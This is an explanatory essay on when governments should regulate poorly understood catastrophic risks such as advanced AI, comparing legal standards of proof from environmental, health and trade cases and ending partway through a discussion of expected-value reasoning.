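# When is a poorly understood catastrophic risk ready for regulation? Past hazards and advanced AI

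## What does it mean to move a risk from research to regulation?

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to society. Examples include pandemics and nuclear war, and some researchers add advanced artificial intelligence (AI). With smaller dangers, governments usually act after the damage has begun to show. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental law professor Edward Parson points out that millions of polluting cars were on the road before regulators began to control exhaust fumes, though the rules did eventually catch up. He adds that such a delay is tolerable only if the environment doesn't suddenly collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime. A catastrophe doesn't meet that condition, so a government that hopes to prevent one has to decide on incomplete evidence.

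Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, describes an official deciding how to respond to a possible catastrophe. Some experts warn her that a new technology, or a line of research on novel pathogens, could end in disaster. Others think disaster unlikely or even impossible. She could do nothing, impose a total ban, or set safety limits, which she would then have to specify. Phillips-Robins argues that officials in this position often ignore the problem, and the essay collects explanations from several disciplines, none of which depends on whether the warning is correct. People discount events they have never lived through. Prevention benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it, and voters rarely reward spending to prevent a disaster fifty years away.

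### The steps between research and a ban

She can choose from at least six kinds of government response, which differ in how binding they are. Hansen and Tickner describe examples of nearly all of them in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review of health and environmental scares. The voluntary example below comes from the AI industry. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

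| Step | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Funded research | Pays for study of the hazard | The US Congress's ten-year programme on acid rain |
| Monitoring | Keeps a standing watch for signs of harm | The US disease surveillance system that followed the swine flu scare of 1976 |
| Voluntary guidance | Recommends conduct without compelling it | AI companies' safety frameworks |
| Process rule | Requires disclosure, testing, record-keeping or reporting, without forbidding the activity | The US warning label on the sweetener saccharin (1977) |
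| Substantive rule | Limits or conditions the activity itself | The US limit on nitrite in bacon (1978) |
| Ban | Forbids the activity | The US withdrawal of permission to irradiate canned bacon (1968) |

Hansen and Tickner count a labelling requirement as regulation, but not a decision to study a suspected risk further. By that definition, a risk moves from research to regulation when the first process rule takes effect. The difference between a process rule and a substantive one can be small. A duty to test a product and publish the result is a process rule, but it becomes substantive once an official can refuse permission because of the result.

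Evidence about a hazard can justify one regulatory step without justifying a stricter one. Nitrite protects cured meat against botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. In the late 1970s scientists found that it also reacts in the body to form compounds that cause cancer. This evidence justified a limit on nitrite but not a ban, because no single substitute served all the same purposes and a ban would have exchanged one danger for another. The US Department of Agriculture lowered the permitted level and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of its monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of detectable amounts of the carcinogens. The European Commission's *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000) states that responses to an uncertain danger range from a research project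 to a binding law, and that a total ban is sometimes disproportionate and sometimes the only adequate response.

There is also a reason to ask for less evidence at the lower steps. The economist Alan Randall, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out, holds that a remedy should face a lower bar if it is likely to produce new evidence about the threat, as reporting and testing duties do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, accordingly asks policymakers to establish reporting by frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The weakness of such rules is that a company can report a danger, comply fully and carry on as before.

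Governments also do not have to take the steps in order. Parson notes that in two disputes over laboratory biology, a moratorium halted the research while experts were still assessing the danger.

### Four kinds of ignorance

People who call a risk poorly understood may mean that they do not know how the harm would happen, how likely it is, how large it would be, or what would prevent it. In practice, people can know some of these things about a risk without knowing the others.

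The mechanism is the causal path from an activity to the harm. A new technology can cause harm through a known mechanism. For example, a novel engine may emit gases whose chemistry is well understood, and regulators can act on that knowledge. Parson finds that nearly all of the hardest environmental disputes of the past half century, including the one over smog from car exhaust, began instead when scientists discovered a new mechanism in products already in wide use.

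Engineers knew how a nuclear reactor could fail but had little idea how often it would. An official US study from 1975, which Hansen and Tickner cite, put the chance of an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year of a reactor's operation. This hundredfold range did not account for human error. Decision theorists use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where no well-founded probability can be given at all.

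In January 1976, a new influenza virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. Scientists understood how influenza spreads, but they didn't know, among other things, how much harm this strain would do. It resembled the strain that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, but when British researchers gave it to six volunteers, four developed minor symptoms and two had no symptoms.

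People most easily forget that they may not know which remedy would work. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a lake that is dying for unclear reasons. One group of scientists thinks that adding iron acetate will save it, another that it will recover anyway, and a third that it will die whatever anyone does. All agree that the chemical will do some harm to animals that drink the water. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, ask how anyone could pick the most effective precaution without understanding the causes. Their objection applies most strongly to measures meant to prevent the harm. Measures that limit damage afterwards can work with less knowledge. For example, the evacuation around the Fukushima reactors in 2011 kept projected radiation deaths among the public near zero,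 by Parson's account, although the upheaval itself killed roughly fifty ill and elderly people.

### Two errors and what they cost

A regulator can err by restricting something harmless (a false positive) or by leaving a real hazard alone (a false negative). Guarding against one error usually makes the other more likely. Researchers mostly guard against false positives, because a false finding corrupts later work, while later experiments can still find what was missed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that regulators should instead guard more against false negatives, because mistakenly believing a substance is safe can kill people.

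The swine flu affair lets us compare the harm done by the two errors. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole US population, and about 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Investigators found Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, in one of every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The programme and the lawsuits together cost around $225 million, based on the sum of the figures in Hansen and Tickner. By comparison, the 1968 influenza pandemic had killed 33,000 people in the US and cost the country $3.9 billion.

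Suppose a measure costs *C*, the unchecked hazard would cost *L*, and the measure would prevent a share *e* of that loss. Acting is then worthwhile on average if the probability of the hazard exceeds *C* / (*e* × *L*). With the figures above and a vaccine that prevented half the loss, the threshold is about 12 percent. The calculation is crude and omits, for example, the vaccine's injuries, but it shows that the threshold shrinks as *L* grows and is close to zero for a large enough catastrophe. That low threshold gives the argument for early action its force, but it also makes sceptics distrust the argument.

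In 1976, one adviser proposed making and storing the vaccine, but waiting for a clearer sign of an epidemic before injecting anyone. That would have avoided most of the injuries. Officials who considered the idea feared privately that distribution would take too long, with some reason. In 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the massive outbreaks began.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a more general reason why the errors do different amounts of harm. In tightly connected systems a failure spreads, so the harm from delay multiplies, whereas the burden of an early safeguard often only adds to the total. The paper compares a fault in an AI system connected to critical infrastructure with the expense of extra guardrails after worrying interim test results. The contrast holds for modest safeguards but is much less convincing for a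 ban on something widely useful, because the lost benefits can multiply too. Some critics say this happened with US nuclear power. They blame its decline after 1979 on excessive caution and link it to the country's dependence on fossil fuels. Parson cites an estimate that coal-fired generation killed 13,200 Americans in 2010. Hansen and Tickner reply that the nuclear industry was already failing for economic reasons, with 122 of 191 planned plants deferred by late 1975. They are probably right about the history, but the critics are still right that blocking a safer technology can cause deaths that nobody attributes to the rule.

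Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged cases of regulators acting on false alarms and accepted four. To count, a case had to involve a measure imposed by a government and later evidence giving at least "high confidence" that the feared risk was absent. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. They conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. An unsettled case may yet prove to be a false alarm, and a list drawn largely from critics' writings cannot be used to estimate how often precautionary rules in general are mistaken. The review does show that most of the critics' best-known cases were poor examples of false alarms.

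### Acting early and acting late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that waiting to learn a technology's effects makes it harder to change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his formula that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". A young technology is easy to alter, but its effects appear only after people have deployed it widely and arranged their lives and businesses around it. By then its owners and users have an interest in keeping it as it is, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list other obstacles he saw to late correction, including experts attached to the established technology and large projects with long lead times.

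Taken literally, the dilemma implies that nobody can control any technology, and Parson thinks history refutes that. People understood rare accidents in civil aviation and nuclear power poorly, but they had strong means of control: competent operators, backup systems at every level, and broad agreement that strict safety was necessary. Parson expects more trouble where a single name, such as "artificial intelligence", covers many loosely related activities, because a rule based on the name may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

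A newer version of the problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, has become standard in AI policy. AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so early action may entrench ineffective measures, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Collingridge worried that the technology would become too entrenched to change. Bengio and colleagues add that a bad rule can become entrenched as well.

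Both problems ease if decisions are easy to reverse. Collingridge advised governments to keep several options open, move in small steps and prefer choices whose errors they could discover and correct quickly. The European Commission similarly requires periodic review of precautionary measures as the science develops. Another approach is to decide the response in advance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes early warning systems in which new evidence of a risk triggers specific safeguards, and others that require a developer to show evidence of safety before release. A trigger is a measurable condition, set beforehand, that obliges someone to act once it is met. All of these approaches assume that early errors are survivable, and small steps don't help if one of them is irreversible and nobody can tell which.

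### Five questions for comparing hazards

Many laws and treaties answer these problems with some form of the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection. The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that these rules share a structure, which Turner and Hartzell summarise. A damage condition specifies the harm, a knowledge condition specifies how well people must understand the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy specifies what to do when both conditions are met. Rules can differ in any of these three parts.

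Manson used the scheme to attack what he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies a precaution. The precaution might also lead to catastrophe, so the principle forbids what it recommends. The natural repair is to require some evidence. Turner and Hartzell answer that nobody has said how much, and that a strict enough standard would make the rule useless in the very uncertain cases it was invented for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel responds by adjusting the parts of the rule to one another. A version of the rule must not forbid the precaution it recommends, and among the precautions that pass this test, it should select the least costly.

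Five questions draw this material together. They are a synthesis and have no official standing.

1. Is there a credible mechanism by which the activity could cause the harm?
2. How strong is the evidence?
3. Would the harm be irreversible, and would it come before research could settle the matter?
4. Is there something measurable to regulate?
5. Is the cost of the measure proportionate?

The questions about mechanism, evidence and irreversibility draw on Manson's damage and knowledge conditions, and the last two questions draw on his remedy. The concern with timing comes from Collingridge. Measurability matters because an inspector needs something to measure, whether a quantity of nitrite or a test score. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on global AI governance, notes that even bans, historically among the more effective tools, raise the problem of specifying the harm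 to avoid. Proportionality appears in the European Commission's guidelines, which consider public acceptability and the effectiveness of each option as well as money.

How well these questions must be answered depends on the regulation being considered. A reporting duty that imposes little burden can be justified by a credible mechanism and thin evidence, because the reports will improve the evidence. A ban on a valuable activity ordinarily needs much stronger evidence. The hard cases are those where the harm would be irreversible and might occur before that evidence is available.

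## How much proof has the law required before a government may act?

Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, from the standard of proof, which determines how convincing the evidence must be. In an ordinary civil lawsuit, the plaintiff carries the burden and must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. That rule suits injuries that have already happened. If governments had to meet it before regulating a catastrophic risk, they could almost never act, because even people who take such risks seriously often put the chance of disaster below 50%. Judges, legislators and diplomats have therefore accepted weaker proof for some hazards, though they have disagreed about how weak it can be.

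### Mine waste in Lake Superior

In a dispute over mine waste, American judges set one of the lowest standards of proof. From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed the crushed rock into Lake Superior, eventually about 67,000 tons a day. Duluth and other towns took their drinking water from the lake. In 1973 the US government and its fellow plaintiffs, who were already suing over ordinary pollution, argued that the waste contained fibres much like amosite, a form of asbestos. Among workers who had inhaled asbestos dust, three to four times the expected number had died of cancer. Nobody knew what the much smaller amounts around Silver Bay would do, or whether swallowing the fibres was harmful.

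The evidence was mixed. Researchers working for the trial court looked for fibres in the bodies of Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years, and found virtually none that they could trace to the company. In experiments on rats, some scientists saw fibres pass through the gut wall and others did not. Arnold Brown, the court's principal expert, testified that as a scientist he could not predict any cancers, but that as a physician he thought a known human carcinogen should not be in people's drinking water. The trial judge ordered the plant to stop its discharges at once, which meant closing it.

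On appeal in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Bright (1975) conceded for a unanimous court that harm was not more likely than not. But federal law allowed the government to act against water pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons", and the court read "endangering" to include potential harm, so an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" that the fibres caused cancer was enough to justify an order against the company.

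The evidence was not enough to justify closing a plant with more than 3,000 workers. The company had offered to spend $243 million on moving its waste to land and filtering its air emissions, and the judges weighed unpredictable health effects against predictable economic damage. They gave the company a reasonable time to switch to land disposal. They required faster action on its airborne dust because the evidence about inhaled fibres was stronger, and they allowed either side to ask for a new timetable if significant new science appeared. The amount of proof therefore affected how quickly the company had to act, as well as whether it had to act.

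### Leaded petrol and the word "endanger"

US refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 to let engines run at higher compression, and by the mid-1970s about 90 percent of American petrol contained it. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the average lead content to half a gram per gallon over five years. The Clean Air Act let the agency control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The Ethyl Corporation and other companies argued that these words required proof of actual harm, which EPA did not have.

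In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the challengers initially won. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that reviews many national regulations, ruled for them two to one. The majority required facts showing that car exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount seriously threatened the health of a substantial part of the population.

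The full court then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had dissented in the first round, wrote the main opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). He began with the ordinary meaning of "endanger", noting that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. Wright also rejected Ethyl's fallback argument that the harm must at least be probable, because danger depends on severity as well as probability, and a "lesser risk of a greater harm" can count. This is a legal version of the calculation in the previous section, where the probability needed to justify action fell as the possible loss rose.

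Wright also explained why EPA could not wait for better studies to provide certainty, which would come only after the damage was done. The feared effects might take a lifetime of exposure to appear, and people had breathed lead at the levels of the day for no more than 15 to 20 years. Everyone breathed it, so researchers had no unexposed group to compare. Food and old paint also put lead into the blood, which made it hard to isolate the effect of cars. Researchers could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses to get an answer sooner.

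The companies also argued that EPA should judge the lead from petrol on its own. Wright answered with an example in which airborne lead raises a person's blood lead level to 30 micrograms per 100 grams, which is harmless, and food adds another 30. The total of 60 can cause poisoning. If regulators had to consider each source separately, they could never regulate any of them.

His opinion allowed EPA to draw conclusions from trends, incomplete data and theoretical projections, but not to act on "hunches or wild guesses". EPA had to give reasons that a court could examine. Before banning an additive outright, it also had to find that the likely substitute would not be as dangerous or more so. That requirement addressed one form of Manson's objection to precaution, that the safeguard may itself do the damage.

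The ruling was a narrow victory for precaution. *Precautionary Controls* (1976), a commentary on the decision in Environmental Law Reporter, found the "entire gamut" of judicial attitudes to precaution among the opinions. The ruling's main precedent, the Lake Superior case, was also less independent than it looks. Judge Bright had borrowed from Wright's earlier dissent to decide that case, and Wright then cited it in support of his own view.

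Congress settled the argument for air pollution in 1977, when it rewrote the Clean Air Act to let EPA regulate pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. The House committee responsible for the bill said it meant to endorse Wright's approach. The new test also replaced a stricter one for national air quality standards, under which, as Wright had pointed out, EPA could list a pollutant only if it had an actual "adverse effect". Congress used nearly the same words that year for substances that might damage the ozone layer. The new wording lets EPA act on a forecast, but Congress did not specify how likely the harm must be.

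### The Benzene case

Three years later the Supreme Court required more proof, under a different law. Benzene, a chemical found in petrol and used in many factories, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, lowered the permitted level in air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had little direct evidence that workers were getting leukaemia at 10 parts per million. It reasoned that scientists knew of no safe level for a carcinogen, so employers should reduce exposure as far as they feasibly could.

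In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, five justices struck down OSHA's new limit on benzene exposure, though they did not all agree on why. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of them, relied on the statute's definition of a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment. He argued that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, so OSHA had to show that the existing level posed a "significant risk" before it could demand a lower one.

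Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be a significant risk. But if regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2 percent benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and take steps to reduce it. He added that the agency did not need to calculate an exact probability and could lean towards overprotection if reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

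Under this opinion, OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not to exist, but it did not have to show that any worker was more likely than not to die. An agency that is 51 percent sure of a one-in-a-thousand danger can meet this test, while one that suspects a much larger danger but has no evidence about its size may fail. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA eventually produced numerical risk estimates and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, so the demand for more proof delayed the rule by most of a decade without changing the limit.

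Stevens's figures are also hard to apply to catastrophes because they describe the chance that one person dies from an exposure. A one-in-a-billion chance of an event that would kill all eight billion people on Earth amounts to eight expected deaths, which a regulator might reasonably take seriously. Stevens did not discuss such a case, but under Wright's approach, the severity of the event would lower the probability the agency had to show.

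The Supreme Court has also sometimes let agencies treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero, as Phillips-Robins notes. In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), for example, it upheld the nuclear regulator's assumption that waste in permanent storage would release no radioactivity. The Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and this deference protects agencies that dismiss a danger as well as those that act on one.

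### Greenhouse gases: the same words, opposite decisions

EPA has since relied on the phrase that Congress adopted in 1977 both to regulate greenhouse gases from cars and to end that regulation. In 2003 it refused a petition to set limits, arguing that it had no power to regulate for climate change and that doing so would be unwise anyway. Massachusetts and other states sued, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four, holding that greenhouse gases fit the Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. To justify not regulating, EPA would have to find that the gases posed no danger or that the science was too uncertain for a reasoned judgement. It could not refuse for policy reasons unconnected with the Act.

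In its December 2009 endangerment finding, EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases together threatened the health and welfare of current and future generations, and that new vehicles contributed to the problem. It relied mainly on large assessments by scientific bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Industry groups and some states complained that EPA had never specified the level of warming or emissions at which the danger began. The D.C. Circuit rejected that complaint in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). Citing Wright's opinion on lead, the court said that EPA had to weigh probability against severity and that the Act did not require it to set a numerical threshold.

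On February 12, 2026, EPA rescinded the finding and repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for road vehicles. It estimated in EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) that this would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs. The legal grounds, which appear in EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), are mostly about the meaning of the statute:

- The agency reads "air pollution" as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), a critique of the repeal, treats this as the first of EPA's main arguments. On this reading, a gas that does harm by warming the whole planet does not count.
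- It invokes the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political importance.
- It argues that vehicle standards are futile, because they cannot materially change the global climate.

EPA's original proposal also attacked the scientific basis of the finding, but the final rule did not adopt those grounds and officially based the repeal on a changed view of the law. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA’s Endangerment Finding Repeal* counters that several of the "statutory" arguments still depend on challenging climate science. This criticism is strongest against the futility argument, since whether a standard makes a material difference to climate damage is partly a scientific question.

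That argument also repeats the companies' objection in the lead case, that a regulator should consider each source by itself. Most environmental problems with many causes would escape regulation if every small contribution counted as negligible. In 2007 the Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim when it decided that Massachusetts could sue, noting that agencies normally deal with large problems one step at a time. But cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in American air, whereas US vehicles produced about 4 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, by EPA's 2009 figures. Cutting lead from petrol could therefore solve much of a national problem, while cutting vehicle emissions in one country reduces global emissions only slightly.

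The argument about local exposure would have larger consequences. If the courts accept it, EPA will be unable to regulate vehicles because of climate damage, however strong the proof, unless Congress changes the law. Judges are also now freer to decide such questions themselves. In the lead case the D.C. Circuit said it owed "great deference" to EPA's reading of the statute, but in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what an ambiguous law means. EPA cites that ruling to support the repeal, but under the same ruling courts owe no deference to the agency's new reading.

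The repeal formally covers only vehicles, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond explains in *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*. Another firm, Van Ness Feldman, says the repeal could also provide a basis for removing greenhouse gas rules from power plants and oil and gas facilities. Van Ness Feldman gave April 20, 2026 as the repeal's effective date.

Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit in February, and a coalition of states including Massachusetts and California followed on March 19. The case has moved slowly. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the repeal, describes an April 22 order that set deadlines for preliminary motions and postponed the main arguments until the judges had decided them. On July 29 many of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause so that EPA could redo its futility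 analysis. They argued in their motion that the final rule contained a new analysis built on methods and data the agency had never disclosed. Menton quotes the motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) and dismisses it as trivial. According to the climate-sceptic site Watts Up With That?, in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), there was still no schedule for the main briefs by mid-August. The case was still pending on November 19 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

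### Two versions of precaution from 1992

The two best-known legal statements of the precautionary principle date from 1992. One is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June. The other is Article 3.3 of the United Nations climate convention, which negotiators adopted in New York in May and countries began signing at the summit. Their wording is similar enough to compare phrase by phrase.

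| Element | Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Climate convention, Article 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A declaration, not binding in itself | A binding treaty |
| General duty | States "shall" apply precaution widely, "according to their capabilities" | Parties "should take precautionary measures" |
| Threat | "serious or irreversible damage" | "serious or irreversible damage" |
| Uncertainty | Lack of "full scientific certainty" "shall not" be a reason for delay | Lack of "full scientific certainty" "should not" be a reason for delay |
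| Cost | Applies to "cost-effective measures" | Applies to "such measures", but adds that climate policies "should be cost-effective" |
| Purpose | "to prevent environmental degradation" | To "anticipate, prevent or minimize the causes of climate change" and reduce its effects |

Principle 15 uses the stronger verb, "shall", but is not binding. Article 3.3 is part of a treaty but uses "should", which leaves governments more room to argue about what they owe. Principle 15 also rules out uncertainty as an excuse only for measures that are already cost-effective, while Article 3.3 covers precautionary measures in general and adds that governments should keep their cost down.

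Both clauses remove one argument for delay, but neither obliges a government to adopt any particular measure. They also do not specify how much evidence is needed before something counts as a threat. "Lack of full scientific certainty" covers both a hazard that scientists are 95 percent sure of and one that a single researcher suspects. European judges and trade tribunals have done more to define this threshold.

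### European rules on hypothetical risk

In a 2000 communication, the European Commission proposed that precaution should begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. Officials could then act if the evaluation gave reasonable grounds for concern but was too incomplete or uncertain to settle the question. The Commission considered the decision about how much risk society should accept a political responsibility, separate from the scientific evaluation.

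The Commission also addressed the burden of proof. European law already required makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives to show that their products were safe before selling them. For other products, authorities or consumers normally had to show the danger. The Commission suggested that officials could, case by case, ask a producer to supply the missing evidence, but did not want to make this a general rule. Such a rule might require anyone introducing a new product to prove that it could never do harm, which is often impossible.

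The EU's Court of First Instance tested these ideas in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers had long added small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. In December 1998 the EU's governments banned four of these antibiotics, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. Officials feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to it, that the resistance would pass to bacteria in people, and that related drugs would then fail against serious hospital infections. Scientists had not shown that the whole chain occurred. The EU's own committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm.

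Pfizer lost its challenge to the ban. The judges held that authorities may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture without scientific support, but that they need not wait until research has fully demonstrated the danger. The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the concern. Authorities may also reject their expert committee's advice, as they did here, if they explain why and rely on evidence of comparable scientific quality. The law that imposed the ban required the Commission to re-examine it by the end of 2000. The case shows that a court can accept incomplete evidence about one link in a causal chain and still reject speculation about the whole chain.

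### Temporary measures under trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a stricter system for restrictions on imported food, animals and plants. Under its Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, usually shortened to SPS, a country normally needs sufficient scientific evidence and a risk assessment to justify such a restriction. Article 5.7 provides an exception for new or poorly studied hazards. In a dispute over Japanese fruit imports in 1999, the WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest tribunal, found four conditions in it, all of which a country must meet:

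1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The country bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It seeks the further information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

Japan had required exporters to prove separately for each variety of a fruit, such as each kind of apple, that their pest treatments worked. It lost the case because it had not looked for evidence on whether the varieties differed, although that evidence would have been fairly easy to collect. A government that imposes a temporary restriction under Article 5.7 must therefore do research.

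A later dispute narrowed the exception. Japan restricted American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees, and argued that some uncertainty remained about how it spread. The Appellate Body ruled in 2003 that uncertainty does not itself make evidence insufficient. Evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, and scientists had studied fire blight for a long time. The exception is therefore a better fit for a hazard that nobody has had time to investigate than for one that experts have studied at length and still disagree about.

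### The International Court of Justice on climate

Most of the earlier cases concerned whether a government was allowed to act, but the most recent major ruling concerns its duty to act. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. The judges found that states must use "due diligence", meaning serious and appropriate efforts, to prevent significant harm to the climate system, including by regulating private companies. How much a state must do depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, assessed with the best available science. The judges also treated precaution as a guide to what diligence requires.

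Advisory opinions do not bind states, though governments and other courts give them considerable weight. The opinion is of limited use for poorly understood hazards, because the judges could rely on decades of IPCC reports and did not have to decide how much diligence a state owes when researchers disagree about whether the danger exists. Legal scholars have nonetheless applied precaution to newer technologies. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI.

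Precaution also does not automatically change who must prove what in an international dispute. Argentina argued before the ICJ that Uruguay should have to prove that a pulp mill on their shared river was harmless. The court rejected this argument in 2010, holding that a precautionary approach may help to interpret a treaty but does not reverse the burden of proof.

### The standards compared

The table lists the standards from least to most demanding. The order is approximate because the statutes and treaties govern different activities, and some concern duties while others concern powers.

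| Standard | Who bears the burden of proof | What evidence suffices | Must the rule change as science changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15 and climate convention Article 3.3 (1992) | Not specified | A threat of serious or irreversible damage, without full certainty | Neither clause requires it |
| ICJ climate opinion (2025) | Normally the state that alleges a breach | Significant risk, judged by likelihood and severity | Yes, diligence must keep up with the best available science |
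| Lake Superior case (1975) | The government | A reasonable medical theory of potential harm | Either side could ask for a new timetable |
| Clean Air Act, after the lead case (1976) and the 1977 amendment | EPA, which must also justify a refusal to decide | A reasoned forecast of danger, with less probability needed for graver harm | EPA revises emission standards "from time to time", with no fixed date for revisiting a finding |
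| European Commission communication (2000) | Usually the authorities, but the producer where a product needs approval before sale | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Yes, through periodic review |
| Pfizer judgment (2002) | The authorities, once they ban a product | Adequate scientific support, though not conclusive proof | The ban in this case had a review date |
| SPS Article 5.7 (in force since 1995) | Disputed between WTO panels | Pertinent information, where too little exists for a full risk assessment | Yes, within a reasonable period |
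| Benzene case (1980) | OSHA | Evidence that a significant risk more likely than not exists | No fixed schedule |
| Clean Air Act rule for listing air pollutants (1970 to 1977) | EPA | An actual adverse effect on health or welfare | EPA could revise its list |

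## How can one decide when nobody can give a probability?

In the case on leaded gasoline, Judge Wright told regulators to weigh the probability of a harm against its severity, but he did not explain what to do when the probability is unknown. Economists have a standard method for weighing the two, but critics say it fails when the probability is a guess, and they have proposed several replacements.

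A hypothetical hazard makes the proposals easier to compare. Suppose a new technology has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody stops it, it will cause a loss of $1,000 billion. A rule costing $15 billion would prevent the entire loss.

### Expected value and benefit-cost analysis

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Never regulating the technology has an expected cost of 0.02 × 1,000, or 20. Regulating now costs 15 whether or not the danger is real. By this measure the government should regulate, even though there is a 98 percent chance that the rule will prevent no harm.

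Benefit-cost analysis applies the same reasoning to public policy. An agency estimates a rule's benefits and costs, usually in money, and the rule passes if the expected benefits are larger. Phillips-Robins distinguishes this from cost-effectiveness analysis, in which the agency takes a goal, such as a certain cut in emissions, as given and looks for the cheapest way to reach it, without assessing whether the goal is worth the cost.

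Averaging makes most sense for a government that takes many small, unrelated gambles, because the good and bad results roughly balance out. Nothing could offset a disaster that ended civilisation. Averaging also has trouble with very large stakes. Phillips-Robins imagines an official who can fund either an air pollution programme that will very probably save a few thousand lives, or research with a tiny chance of preventing terrorists from causing human extinction. The American judge Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion or more, so reducing its probability by one in a million would be worth at least $600 million. However small the research's chance of success, averaging will favour it if the cost assigned to extinction is high enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism.

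The preference for a minuscule chance of an enormous benefit over a certain but modest one is harder to reject than it looks. Most people would prefer a 99.999 percent chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one. They would presumably also accept a slightly lower chance of saving many more, and then a slightly lower chance again of saving more still. If every step is an improvement, a minuscule chance of saving an enormous number of lives is better than the certainty of saving one, and it is difficult to say which step is mistaken.

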